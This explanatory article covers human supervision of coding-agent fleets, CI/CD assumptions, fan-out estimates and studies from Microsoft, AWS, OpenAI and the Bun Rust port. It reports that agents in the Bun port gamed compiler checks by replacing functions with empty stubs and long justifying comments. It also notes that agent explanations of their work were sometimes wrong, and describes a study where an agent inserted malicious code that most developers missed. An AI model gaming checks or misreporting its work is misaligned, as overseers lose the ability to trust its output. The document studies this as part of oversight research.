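# Human supervision of coding-agent fleets and the assumptions built into CI/CD pipelines

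## Coding agents, delivery pipelines and what the pipelines assume

A coding agent is a language model that plans and carries out a programming task by itself. It reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. A session is one instance of an agent working on one task. Sessions can run for minutes or hours without help, so a developer can start several and move between them. A fleet is many sessions running at the same time for one person or team. Some teams add an orchestrator agent, which splits up the work, starts the other agents and reports to the human.

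A fleet mostly produces proposed code changes, which go through the same CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline as changes from people. This pipeline is the series of automated steps that build, test and deploy each change. Engineers designed it around people, who write and approve changes, and scripts, which run the same lines every time. An agent has some features of both but doesn't fully fit either category. The pipeline also contains much of a software team's governance, meaning the rules, permissions, approvals and records that determine what agents may do and who is accountable for it. It therefore matters which of the pipeline's assumptions fail for agents and which still hold.

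### One change, from commit to deployment

Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), the current version of an essay from 2001, follows a developer making a small change to a program that calculates how long magic potions last. The program must now account for the phase of the moon for flying potions. The developer first copies the mainline, the shared branch that holds the current state of the product, and builds and tests it before changing anything, so that any later failure points to the new work. After about an hour of editing the code and its tests, the developer pulls the mainline again, and a test fails. A colleague has meanwhile moved part of a function's logic into the places that call it, and the moon code contains a new call that the colleague could not have seen. The developer adjusts the call and the tests pass.

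A commit is a saved snapshot of the files that also records the author, the time and the previous commit. Git, the dominant version control system, computes each commit's identifier from its content, so changing the content changes the identifier.

Fowler's developer pushes the commit straight to the mainline. On many teams, the developer first opens a pull request, which submits the change for checks and approval before anyone merges it. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, a new pull request can start a workflow. GitHub's documentation describes a workflow as a text file in the repository that sets out one or more jobs, each made up of steps. A step runs either a script that the team wrote or an "action" that someone published for reuse. The steps normally run in order on a fresh virtual machine. For the potion change, they might fetch the commit, install the libraries, compile the program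 and run the tests. The pull request then shows the result of each test.

Next a colleague reads the change and approves it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. The highest level of its *Source* track requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. This is a form of separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. The approved change then merges into the main codebase. Busy companies often use a merge queue, which first tests approved changes together, in order. A final workflow builds the merged code into an artifact, such as an installable program, and deploys it to production.

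### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A process is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result. People who call a pipeline deterministic may mean its build, its test verdict or its list of commands, and any one of these can be deterministic without the others.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified output files bit by bit. This is usually checked by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes. The build environment includes library versions, configuration flags and sometimes the machine's language setting. Timestamps are a common problem, because a compiler that writes the current time into its output will not produce the same file twice. To keep inputs the same between builds, developers pin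 them, which means naming an exact version of each. Fowler's rule for library code is never to ask for "the latest version", and old compilers should stay available in case someone has to build earlier code.

Developers often trace a bug by searching old commits for the first one that shows it. This works only if rebuilding an old commit produces the same program as before. Rolling back a bad release also depends on this if the team has not kept the old artifact and must rebuild it. An auditor can also rebuild the program on an independent machine and, if the hashes match, confirm that the published file came from the stated source.

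If nobody rebuilds an artifact, an auditor can use its build provenance, a record of how it was produced. SLSA's provenance format covers the build platform, the external parameters and, to the extent that the platform has this information, the files fetched during the build. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, software for which an attacker published a version that was not built from the purported source code. Provenance would have identified the real sources and let users detect the substitution.

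Many real builds are not bit-for-bit reproducible. SLSA does not require reproducibility, partly because some builds cannot easily achieve it. An early draft required reproducible builds at its top level. The current version allows matching rebuilds on independent platforms as one way to meet its build requirements, and leaves open whether a future level will require reproducibility. Most teams probably rely on the weaker assumption that the same commit with the same pinned inputs produces a program that behaves the same way.

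A reproducible program can still fail a test on Monday and pass it on Tuesday, because the test waits on a slow network or depends on which of two processes finishes first. Engineers call such a test flaky. Fowler treats the whole build as failed if a single test fails ("99.9% green is still red"), which makes sense only if a failed test means something is wrong with the code. According to IEEE's *Continuous integration*, the prerequisites of the practice include a test suite that people trust enough to act on, and without them the tools produce reports nobody uses.

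If the same commit can pass on one run and fail on another, a search for the commit that introduced a bug can lead to the wrong one. Rollbacks also become less reliable, because the team returns to an older version on the grounds that it passed, and it may have passed by luck. For the same reason, a record saying "all tests passed" next to a commit is weak evidence for an auditor.

People who read a pipeline file also expect the commands in it to be the ones that run. If a commit passed yesterday and fails today, fixed commands let the engineer rule out the pipeline itself as the cause. A rollback script has to do the same thing in an emergency as it did in rehearsal. A reviewer who approves a change to the pipeline file is approving what will run, so an auditor can later read the file instead of reconstructing each run.

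This property did not fully hold even before coding agents. In a March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) conceded that the dependencies of its workflows are "not deterministic". A workflow file can refer to a published action by a tag, and the action's maintainer can point that tag at new code, so an unchanged file can run different code. If an attacker gets control of a popular action, the malicious version can immediately reach every workflow that refers to it. To fix this, GitHub planned to add a section to the workflow file that locks every direct and indirect dependency to a commit identifier, so that a mismatch stops the run before any job starts.

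### Before the commit or inside the pipeline

None of these properties concerns how the code came to exist. Two programmers asked for the moon-phase feature will write different patches, and if one of them is asked again a month later, the result will probably be a third. Pipelines have coped with this from the beginning because their work starts at the commit. SLSA's terminology draws the same boundary. It defines source as what persons directly authored or reviewed, and treats it as the beginning of the supply chain, so provenance goes no further back. One of SLSA's guiding principles is to trust code rather than individuals, on the reasoning that code is static and can be analyzed, while people make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act in bad faith.

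So an agent that writes code before the commit breaks none of the three assumptions. Its patch may differ each time someone runs the same prompt, but the committed version is fixed text with an identifier. The pipeline builds and tests that version like any other code, using the same commands from the pipeline file. An agent can write a flaky test or forget to pin a library, but so can a person.

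Daniel Meppiel argues in *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery*, a chapter of an online handbook, that an agent is not a tool in the way a compiler is, since the same input produces different output on different runs. That is correct, but the compiler runs after the commit, while the agent works before it, replacing a programmer whose output was never that consistent either. Agents add volume, with more builds to run and more pull requests for the same reviewers. With enough merges, even a test that rarely fails without cause will regularly hold up work.

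SLSA's definition of source requires that persons authored *or reviewed* it. A commit that an agent wrote and no person reviewed would therefore not count as source, even though it would build and test exactly like the others. This is an accountability problem, which reproducible builds do not solve.

Other agents run as a step inside the pipeline. The workflow gives the model instructions in ordinary language, and the model decides during the run which tools to call. *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's account of the security of its own system for running such agents, describes agents as non-deterministic, taking in untrusted input, reasoning over the state of the repository and making decisions at runtime.

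If a team places an agent just before the compiler and tells it to fix any errors and continue, the same commit can produce two different programs. If an agent judges whether a change is good enough to merge, it may accept the change and then reject the same code an hour later. In both pipelines, English instructions replace commands, so an auditor can no longer tell what ran by reading the pipeline file.

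All of this depends on what the agent step is for. A step that labels incoming bug reports also chooses its own commands, but nothing in the shipped software depends on them. GitHub's FAQ for its agentic workflows makes a similar distinction, leaving builds, tests and deployments to conventional workflows and giving agents tasks that need interpretation, such as sorting issues or proposing improvements for human review.

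Some mixed cases can also be classified by the agent's position. If an agent inside a workflow only opens a pull request, its code goes through the pipeline from the start, like anyone else's. If an agent writes the pipeline file and a person approves it, the pipeline runs the commands in that file just as it would if a person had written them.

### Declared resources and single actors

Pipelines also depend on two assumptions that have little to do with repeatability, and an agent can violate them before or after the commit.

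One assumption is that the pipeline's configuration names every package, credential, tool and server before the run starts, which makes them declared resources. Say the potion program needs a calendar library. A lockfile in the repository records the library's exact version and a hash of its contents, and the install step fetches exactly that file or stops. GitLab's *Reproducible Builds* extends this to every input of a build and uses the term "hermetic" for it.

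Credentials can work the same way. A scoped secret is a password or token that the platform releases only in a stated context, for instance a production key released only to the deployment workflow. GitHub announced scoped secrets in its March 2026 roadmap. At the time, its secrets applied to a whole repository or organization, and reusable workflows passed them along by default.

A discovered resource is one that an agent finds and decides to use while running. For example, an agent told to get the moon-phase tests passing might find an astronomy package that nobody listed, install it and continue working.

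The declarations never did much to restrict what a pipeline could fetch, though. According to the same roadmap, GitHub's hosted machines allowed unrestricted outbound network access. Even at its highest current build level, SLSA treats the list of fetched files as best effort, so if a build script downloads a second script that downloads an archive, the archive may be missing from the record. Declaring resources still worked tolerably well because a script fetches only what somebody wrote into it, or into something it downloads, whereas an agent with the same network access isn't limited in this way.

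The other assumption is that each action has one actor. Single-actor authentication is an access check that records one identity per action and cannot distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. An earlier version of SLSA required at least one strongly authenticated identity and a timestamp for every change, which was sensible when the identity and the author were the same person. If a developer named Ana lets an agent commit with her access token, the check succeeds and the log reads "Ana". Meppiel points out that such a log is accurate but misleading because it omits the delegation, the instructions and how much of the result Ana read.

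The current version of SLSA distinguishes a "trusted person", who is human, from a "trusted robot", which is automation for explicitly defined contexts whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally. A coding agent that uses a developer's token and does whatever that developer last typed is hard to fit into either category.

### What a supervision ratio counts

How much of this a person can supervise depends on how many agents that person has. A supervision ratio is the number of agents per responsible person, though the published figures do not all measure the same thing. The metric goes back to Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which drew on a survey of 31,000 workers and introduced the "human-agent ratio" for office work in general. The report put two questions to managers: how many agents a role or task needs, and how many humans are needed to guide them.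 If the ratio is too low, both people and agents are underused, and if it is too high, the person can no longer exercise judgment, the company takes on risk and the employee burns out.

Microsoft called the right ratio "task-specific" and gave no figure. Its later *AI at work* describes a researcher with three agents, one to collect new papers, one to help with statistics and one to draft briefs. Creative Strategies' *From Org Chart to Work Chart*, an analyst's account of the idea, suggests two or three agents per person in human resources and perhaps 300 in supply-chain operations. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

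Others later used the same name for different quantities. In *The Human-Agent Ratio*, the consultancy Reply counts the agents a company deploys per employee, which measures adoption but not whether anyone supervises them. Shah (2026), in *Human-Agent Ratio*, a guide from the coding-tool vendor Augment Code, uses the term for the number of agents whose output the engineers have time to check.

In Shah's example, eight engineers work 320 hours a week and may spend a quarter of that, 80 hours, on oversight. Reviewing each other's pull requests takes 40 hours, which leaves 40 for agents. An agent that opens eight pull requests a week needs 12 hours of oversight, made up of 1.25 hours of review per pull request and two hours of administration, so the team can sustain three agents. A six-person platform team in the same guide, whose agents make small and easily reversible changes, can sustain fourteen.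 The inputs are invented and the publisher sells agents, so neither result is evidence about real teams, but the gap between them shows how much the number of agents a team can sustain depends on the review time per change.

The ambiguity is worse with coding agents, because engineers can start sessions, follow them and check their output at different times and in different numbers. For example, an engineer might leave twenty sessions running overnight, follow three of them live the next morning and review eight pull requests before going home. A company could announce any of these numbers as the number of agents one engineer handles, even though the eight are pull requests, not agents. Fan-out, a measure from research on human supervision of robots, instead estimates how many agents one person could keep busy, based on how long an agent runs alone and how long each intervention takes.

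## How many sessions one developer can follow: two studies at Microsoft

### The fan-out formula

In the early 2000s Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. A robot that needs 1 minute of attention in every 10 takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so the operator can keep ten of them going. In general:

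fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The same arithmetic works for coding agents if neglect time is measured from the developer's prompt until the agent finishes, gets stuck or asks a question. If each agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the formula gives 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 agents, with nine working while the developer deals with the tenth.

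Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a version without the "+ 1", which divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The two versions give the same result if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question is more like a factory robot that stands still during setup. For such a machine, Olsen and Wood's version gives nine, the number actually working.

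Ten is a best case. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the conditions an operator would need to reach it. Requests for help would have to come one at a time and get an immediate answer. The operator could never be idle while a vehicle needed something, and would always have to attend to the right vehicle. None of these conditions holds in practice, so the paper's corrected formula adds waiting time to interaction time. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Operators also need time to reorient themselves when they switch vehicles.

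For a developer, reorienting means working out what the agent was supposed to do, what it has tried and why it stopped. If that takes 2 minutes, each intervention lasts 3 minutes instead of 1, and the formula gives 9 / 3 + 1 = 4 agents. For the developer to supervise ten again, each agent would have to run alone for 27 minutes at a time.

A drop of that size is consistent with research on drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation, and the predicted number of vehicles per operator fell by up to 67%. The main cause was lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator had not realized a vehicle needed attention. Even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

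The formula also overestimates how many agents a developer can handle if someone works out the interaction time with two agents and applies it to twelve. Interaction time grows with the number of agents because the developer has more states to remember and more agents to choose from at each switch. Olsen and Goodrich thought that recovering context probably contributed most to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

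Olsen and Wood tested their version with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time competed for prize money, each with 18 robots available. Each person kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With the route-planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Better autonomy therefore greatly increased fan-out. The researchers had at first overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because they had timed robots running without a user. Real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to sort out a small problem.

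In another race, they changed only the robots' speed. People kept 4.4 of the slowest robots moving on average, but only 1.6 of the same type at five times the speed, because a fast robot needs new instructions sooner. Comparing coding teams by their number of agents can therefore mislead, because a developer with slow agents can run more of them without finishing any more work.

### Three sessions at a time

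Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, provide some of the best evidence on what developers do. In mid-June 2026 they interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organization who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. Half were PhD interns, and the rest were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers. On average, participants did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI.

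Three sessions at once was the most common setup, reported by eight of the 14 participants, and most worked with two to four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described assigning small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. Some teams elsewhere report up to 50 agents per engineer, but these participants were mostly describing sessions they monitored.

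If a person can keep at most three agents busy, the formula implies that each agent needs a minute of attention for every two minutes it works alone. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since some people might stop at three for other reasons. Participants mostly started extra sessions to fill time while waiting for the first, and someone with enough to do has no reason to open a fourth. One participant who ran five or six sessions described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine," which is roughly what someone who has reached their fan-out should experience.

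All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. The researchers derived a framework called PILOT from the participants' workarounds, which stands for planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Most of these five habits can be read as attempts to change one of the times in the formula.

Agents can run longer without help when developers plan the tasks and keep each agent's work separate. Before starting, participants broke the work into smaller tasks and wrote down the relevant files, constraints and success criteria. They often chose one session to watch closely and left the others to check later. Eleven of the 14 divided the code so that agents would not touch each other's work, and some gave each agent its own branch or working copy of the repository. One participant found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks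 one after another would have. Another set no boundaries and resolved the conflicts afterward.

Keeping a log reduces the time it takes to recover context. One participant came back to a window and could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given Copilot. Seven of the 14 participants kept text files of plans, decisions and results, which they could read or feed into the next session. But a developer can end up reading these files instead of the code, and one participant said, "I'm not looking at code."

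The other two habits, observing and triaging, help developers notice in time that an agent needs something. Ten participants arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, while four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between them. Participants watched for four signs: a finished task, a request for clarification, an error, or a delay longer than expected. Requests and errors needed the fastest response, but participants missed these most often. They would return to a window and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell had found that this kind of unnoticed waiting was the main source of delay with drones.

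### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues then built a tool around these habits, ParallelPilot, which runs next to the developer's normal coding tools. A planning page works out which tasks depend on each other or edit the same file, and assigns them to agents, three by default. A logger summarizes each session. A dashboard shows every agent's state and makes a card blink when an agent has a question, hits an error or seems stuck. When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result before moving it to "done."

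In mid-August 2026 the researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 people from the company. Each participant worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and which project went with ParallelPilot, so that practice or an easier project would not favor either condition. In each condition participants had 20 minutes to complete six tickets, which are short descriptions of work to be done. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions, make plans and take notes.

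| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| "I noticed when an agent finished, stalled, or needed my input" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
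| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trust in the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

With the tool, people completed tickets 63% faster and ran about one more agent at their peak. They also completed more tickets and were much better at noticing when an agent needed something. All four gains were statistically significant. The last three rows show no significant change. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. But it did detect a large improvement in awareness, and any effect on control was much smaller.

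The participants' comments suggest why. Noticing that an agent has stopped doesn't tell a developer whether its approach is any good. Without the tool, people had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which was tedious but refreshed their memory of the work. With the tool, they could skip this. One participant described "giving up my internal representation," and another noticed a tendency to move on instead of asking follow-up questions and inspecting the work. Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

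It is also unclear how much of the speed came from better supervision, because the experiment tested all the tool's components together. The tool used a language model to plan the work, so part of the gain may have come from a better division of tasks. Participants whose ratings of coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but the researchers detected no link to actual output. This analysis was exploratory and covered only 16 people, but it hints that planning mattered more than the dashboard. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for instance by asking Copilot which tickets would edit the same file. That would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

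Fifteen of the 16 participants called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work, so practiced developers might manage more agents. The tickets also limited how many agents were useful. In each project two tickets changed the same file and another two depended on each other, which left about four that could safely start at once. The average peak of 3.25 agents is fairly close to that limit. Olsen and Wood had the same problem in their mazes and called it task saturation, meaning that the task runs out of useful work before the operator runs out of attention. The comfortable number of 4.00 is a guess by people who had just spent 20 minutes with a new tool. In such a short block they also had little chance to forget what an agent was doing, so recovering context was probably easier than in a normal working day.

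The biggest limitation is that neither condition required participants to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that the finished tickets matched real changes in the code, but they did not measure whether participants could tell good code from bad or understood what the agents had written. The experiment therefore measured how many agents people could follow live, but not how many agents' work they could vouch for, which approving a pull request requires.

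Review time can greatly reduce the number of agents one developer can supervise. In the earlier example, an agent runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, including the time to recover context, so the formula gives four agents. If the developer also spends 6 minutes reading the resulting code, each intervention lasts 9 minutes and the formula gives two. The 6 minutes are invented, but the calculation needs to include review time if the developer has to approve the code.

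### Oversight before and after the run

Three Microsoft researchers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), studied how developers check agents' work, which the ParallelPilot experiment left out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee coding agents. The paper came out in June 2026, but the interviews took place in July and August 2025, almost a year before those for ParallelPilot. The interview guide had no question about how many agents a person ran at once, so the study is more useful for understanding how people check an agent's work than how many agents they can handle.

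The researchers found four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts. In one of these, developers set controls in advance by writing a standing instruction file for the repository or listing things that the agent may never delete. Some participants spent a long time on configuration, while others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little real control over the agent either way.

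The other is co-planning, where the developer and the agent work out a plan together. The developer divides the task into small pieces that can each be tested separately, questions the agent's proposals and sometimes writes the crucial lines of code. One participant had learned from experience not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later. Planning takes attention, but participants hoped it would save them more attention during review and repair.

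Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only skimmed it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through didn't work well. One developer found that once an agent went wrong, the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped live monitoring because the tasks were small. On production software, participants usually gave agents jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes only on prototypes or for a few heavy users. A one-minute run is hardly worth watching, but it also leaves the developer little time for other work. If the agent runs for 1 minute and planning the task and checking the result take 5 minutes together, the fan-out is 1 / 5 + 1 = 1.2. Longer runs should make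 it easier to supervise several agents, as long as review time doesn't grow just as fast.

Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, and many found it hard. They had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written. One spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size. Every correction also required another round of review, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change something else. People checked more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code when making their own decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

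### Four shortcuts

Developers used four shortcuts in review. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations to too much output and too little time. Each shortcut shortens the intervention and so raises fan-out. In the example above, a developer who accepts a passing test run instead of reading the code for 6 minutes goes from two agents back to four. This looks like better supervision from the outside, but the developer knows less about the code.

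Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct is the shortcut that matters most for a delivery pipeline, because the pipeline's result depends on the same tests. Several participants pointed out that it works only if the tests are good. One argued that nobody would need to read the source code if humans took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That position is coherent, but the condition is very hard to meet. Some participants had the agent write the tests as well, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may well build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

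Participants also judged the work by the agent's plan. If the plan looked right, they assumed that the agent had followed it, so they skipped much of the code. But one complained that agents sometimes didn't follow instructions, and another estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time and that the wrong ones sounded as confident as the correct ones. Reading a plan helps catch a bad idea early, but the plan is weak evidence of what the agent did afterward.

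People also commonly skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes or a diagram it had drawn of the code. Skimming can reveal a missing component or an unnecessary function, but it's much less likely to reveal a wrong condition inside a function that looks fine from the outside.

The riskiest shortcut is probably trusting the agent more on unfamiliar work, where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two models trained on similar material can easily make the same mistake.

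The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts let bad code through, because the researchers collected people's accounts and did not test the code. Long and colleagues cite a more direct test by Ye, Zou and colleagues, in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code into their software, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code.

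## Up to fifty agents per engineer: AWS, OpenAI and the Bun rewrite

Most of the Microsoft employees who ran coding sessions in parallel ran two to four at a time. Some companies report more than ten times as many. Kathy Kam leads the engineers who build and use Kiro, a coding-agent product from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed her for *One engineer, 50 agents* and reports that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once.

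### What the large numbers count

The figure of 50 refers to agents running, not agents followed live or pull requests reviewed. It includes agents that plan, review, fix and open pull requests as well as those that write the code. If five agents work on each change, 50 agents are working on ten changes. Fifty is also a maximum, and it doesn't show how many agents an engineer has running on a typical day, for how many hours, or how many defects get through.

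Under the fan-out formula, an engineer who spends 3 minutes on each intervention can keep 50 independent agents busy only if each one runs alone for 147 minutes between interventions. If the agents work in ten groups and each group needs the engineer only once per round, 27 minutes is enough.

Ordinary use is far from fifty agents per engineer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in interactive sessions around the start of the year, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Models have improved since then and the data leave out background runs, but a developer who opened 50 such sessions could not keep up with them.

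*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The move covered 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, one engineer was running about 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude. While fixing compiler errors, the agents worked in 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent fixed the code, two only reviewed the fix, and one applied the reviewers' corrections.

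OpenAI's best-known figure is the number of pull requests merged per engineer, not the number of agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and the pipeline configuration. Over five months, a team of three engineers that later grew to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. A team running 50 agents per engineer could merge at the same rate, since one change may pass through many agents and some of OpenAI's runs lasted more than six hours. People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, so the 3.5 doesn't measure how many they reviewed.

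### Tests, written rules and reviewing agents

Unlike most projects, Bun had a thorough test suite that worked on both the old program and the new one. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on the language of Bun's code. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

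The agents also had written instructions. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed. The first attempt at the full set still went wrong within about two minutes, because agents sharing one working copy ran Git commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, often adding a long comment to justify it. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

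For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for faults like these. He corrected the instructions instead of the code. This mattered because a corrected instruction changes the behavior of every agent that uses it, rather than fixing a single mistake. The fan-out formula assumes that each agent needs its own intervention, so it underestimates how many agents a person can run when the agents all make the same mistake and one edit fixes it.

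The port still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before broke. The team has fixed them all. One arose because Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every build, while the Rust version drops it from the builds that users get. The two lines looked equivalent and the debug build worked, so neither the tests nor the reviewing agents caught the mistake. Nineteen is few for a million added lines, but it includes only the regressions that somebody noticed. The port is in real use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the version number of the unreleased Bun inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping it. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

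OpenAI's team started from an empty repository, so it had no earlier program to test against and relied more on written rules. An instruction file of about 100 lines points agents to design documents and plans in the repository. Linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules, reject code that breaks the planned architecture, and their error messages include repair instructions. When human testing became the bottleneck, the team let agents start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs. An agent can now reproduce a bug, fix it and record videos of the failure and the repaired version.

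Agents do nearly all the reviewing too. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they all approve. Agents often merge their own pull requests, so code can enter the product without the human review that SLSA would require. The team also keeps few checks that can block a merge, and often just reruns flaky tests. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible on a slower team, but argues that here mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. That is reasonable for a product with some hundreds of internal users and a few outside testers, but would be much less so for a payment system. Lopopolo gives no defect rate, so it is unclear how often corrections were needed.

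Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up, work that the count of pull requests doesn't include. The team later wrote down its preferences as rules and set background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which people can review in under a minute. The team doesn't yet know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

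A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, is more cautious about the purpose of such rules. It argues that a good setup should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. One developer's experience, described in techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline*, supports this. Two agents criticize every plan before any coding begins. For one redesign they found 12 problems in two rounds, and a reviewing agent later caught a security hole that would have let any user write in any chat. Yet the developer usually still finds something missing from plans the agents have approved, and counted 32 corrections after implementation across 17 pull requests, although none of the errors became a production bug.

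Kiro's team puts most of its human attention into preparation before an agent runs. Kam says that without planning, an agent produces something that works well for its own task but is "not great for everyone else." Her engineers therefore spend much of their time dividing up work and writing team conventions, so that each agent can run with as few interruptions as possible.

They also sort decisions by how hard they are to undo, using Amazon's terms "two-way door" and "one-way door." Small extensions to Kiro are two-way doors. The team wants as many of them as possible because it can withdraw one without affecting much else. The way Kiro handles memory is a one-way door because users come to rely on it, so the team considers such choices more carefully. Sorting decisions this way lets people spend their limited time where a mistake would do the most damage, though it doesn't make the agents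 more accurate.

Doerrfeld's advice from the interview is to track rollbacks and re-prompts (times when someone had to instruct the agent again) instead of lines of code and pull requests, which people can inflate. Re-prompts are close to the interventions in the fan-out formula, so fewer re-prompts should mean that one engineer can run more agents. But they also fall when engineers stop looking closely, and neither rollbacks nor re-prompts reveal a fault that nobody has noticed.

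### Orchestrator agents

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes the problem orchestrator agents are meant to solve. Groth, who develops Mac apps alone, used to copy bug reports from a customer-support session into a coding session and had to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. The agents couldn't see each other. In late August 2026, Groth began giving each project an orchestrator that doesn't write code itself. It opens a separate session for each piece of work, coordinates the sessions and is Groth's main point of contact. At first, each session's title showed whether it had a pull request ready, needed an answer or was stuck, much like the status cards in ParallelPilot.

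This leaves a person with fewer conversations to follow, but they still have to make the decisions in them. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) gives one of the few figures for the human time involved. Seven agents built a system in 78 hours, with separate sessions for areas such as infrastructure, the user interface and accounts, and a head agent to coordinate them. Zehentleitner needed only one chat window but still put in between 20 and 24 hours. If the 78 hours ran without a break, that is six to seven and a half hours a day, about a normal working day.

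### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

A coding agent that asks permission for every command cannot run alone for long. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. People who approve almost all requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

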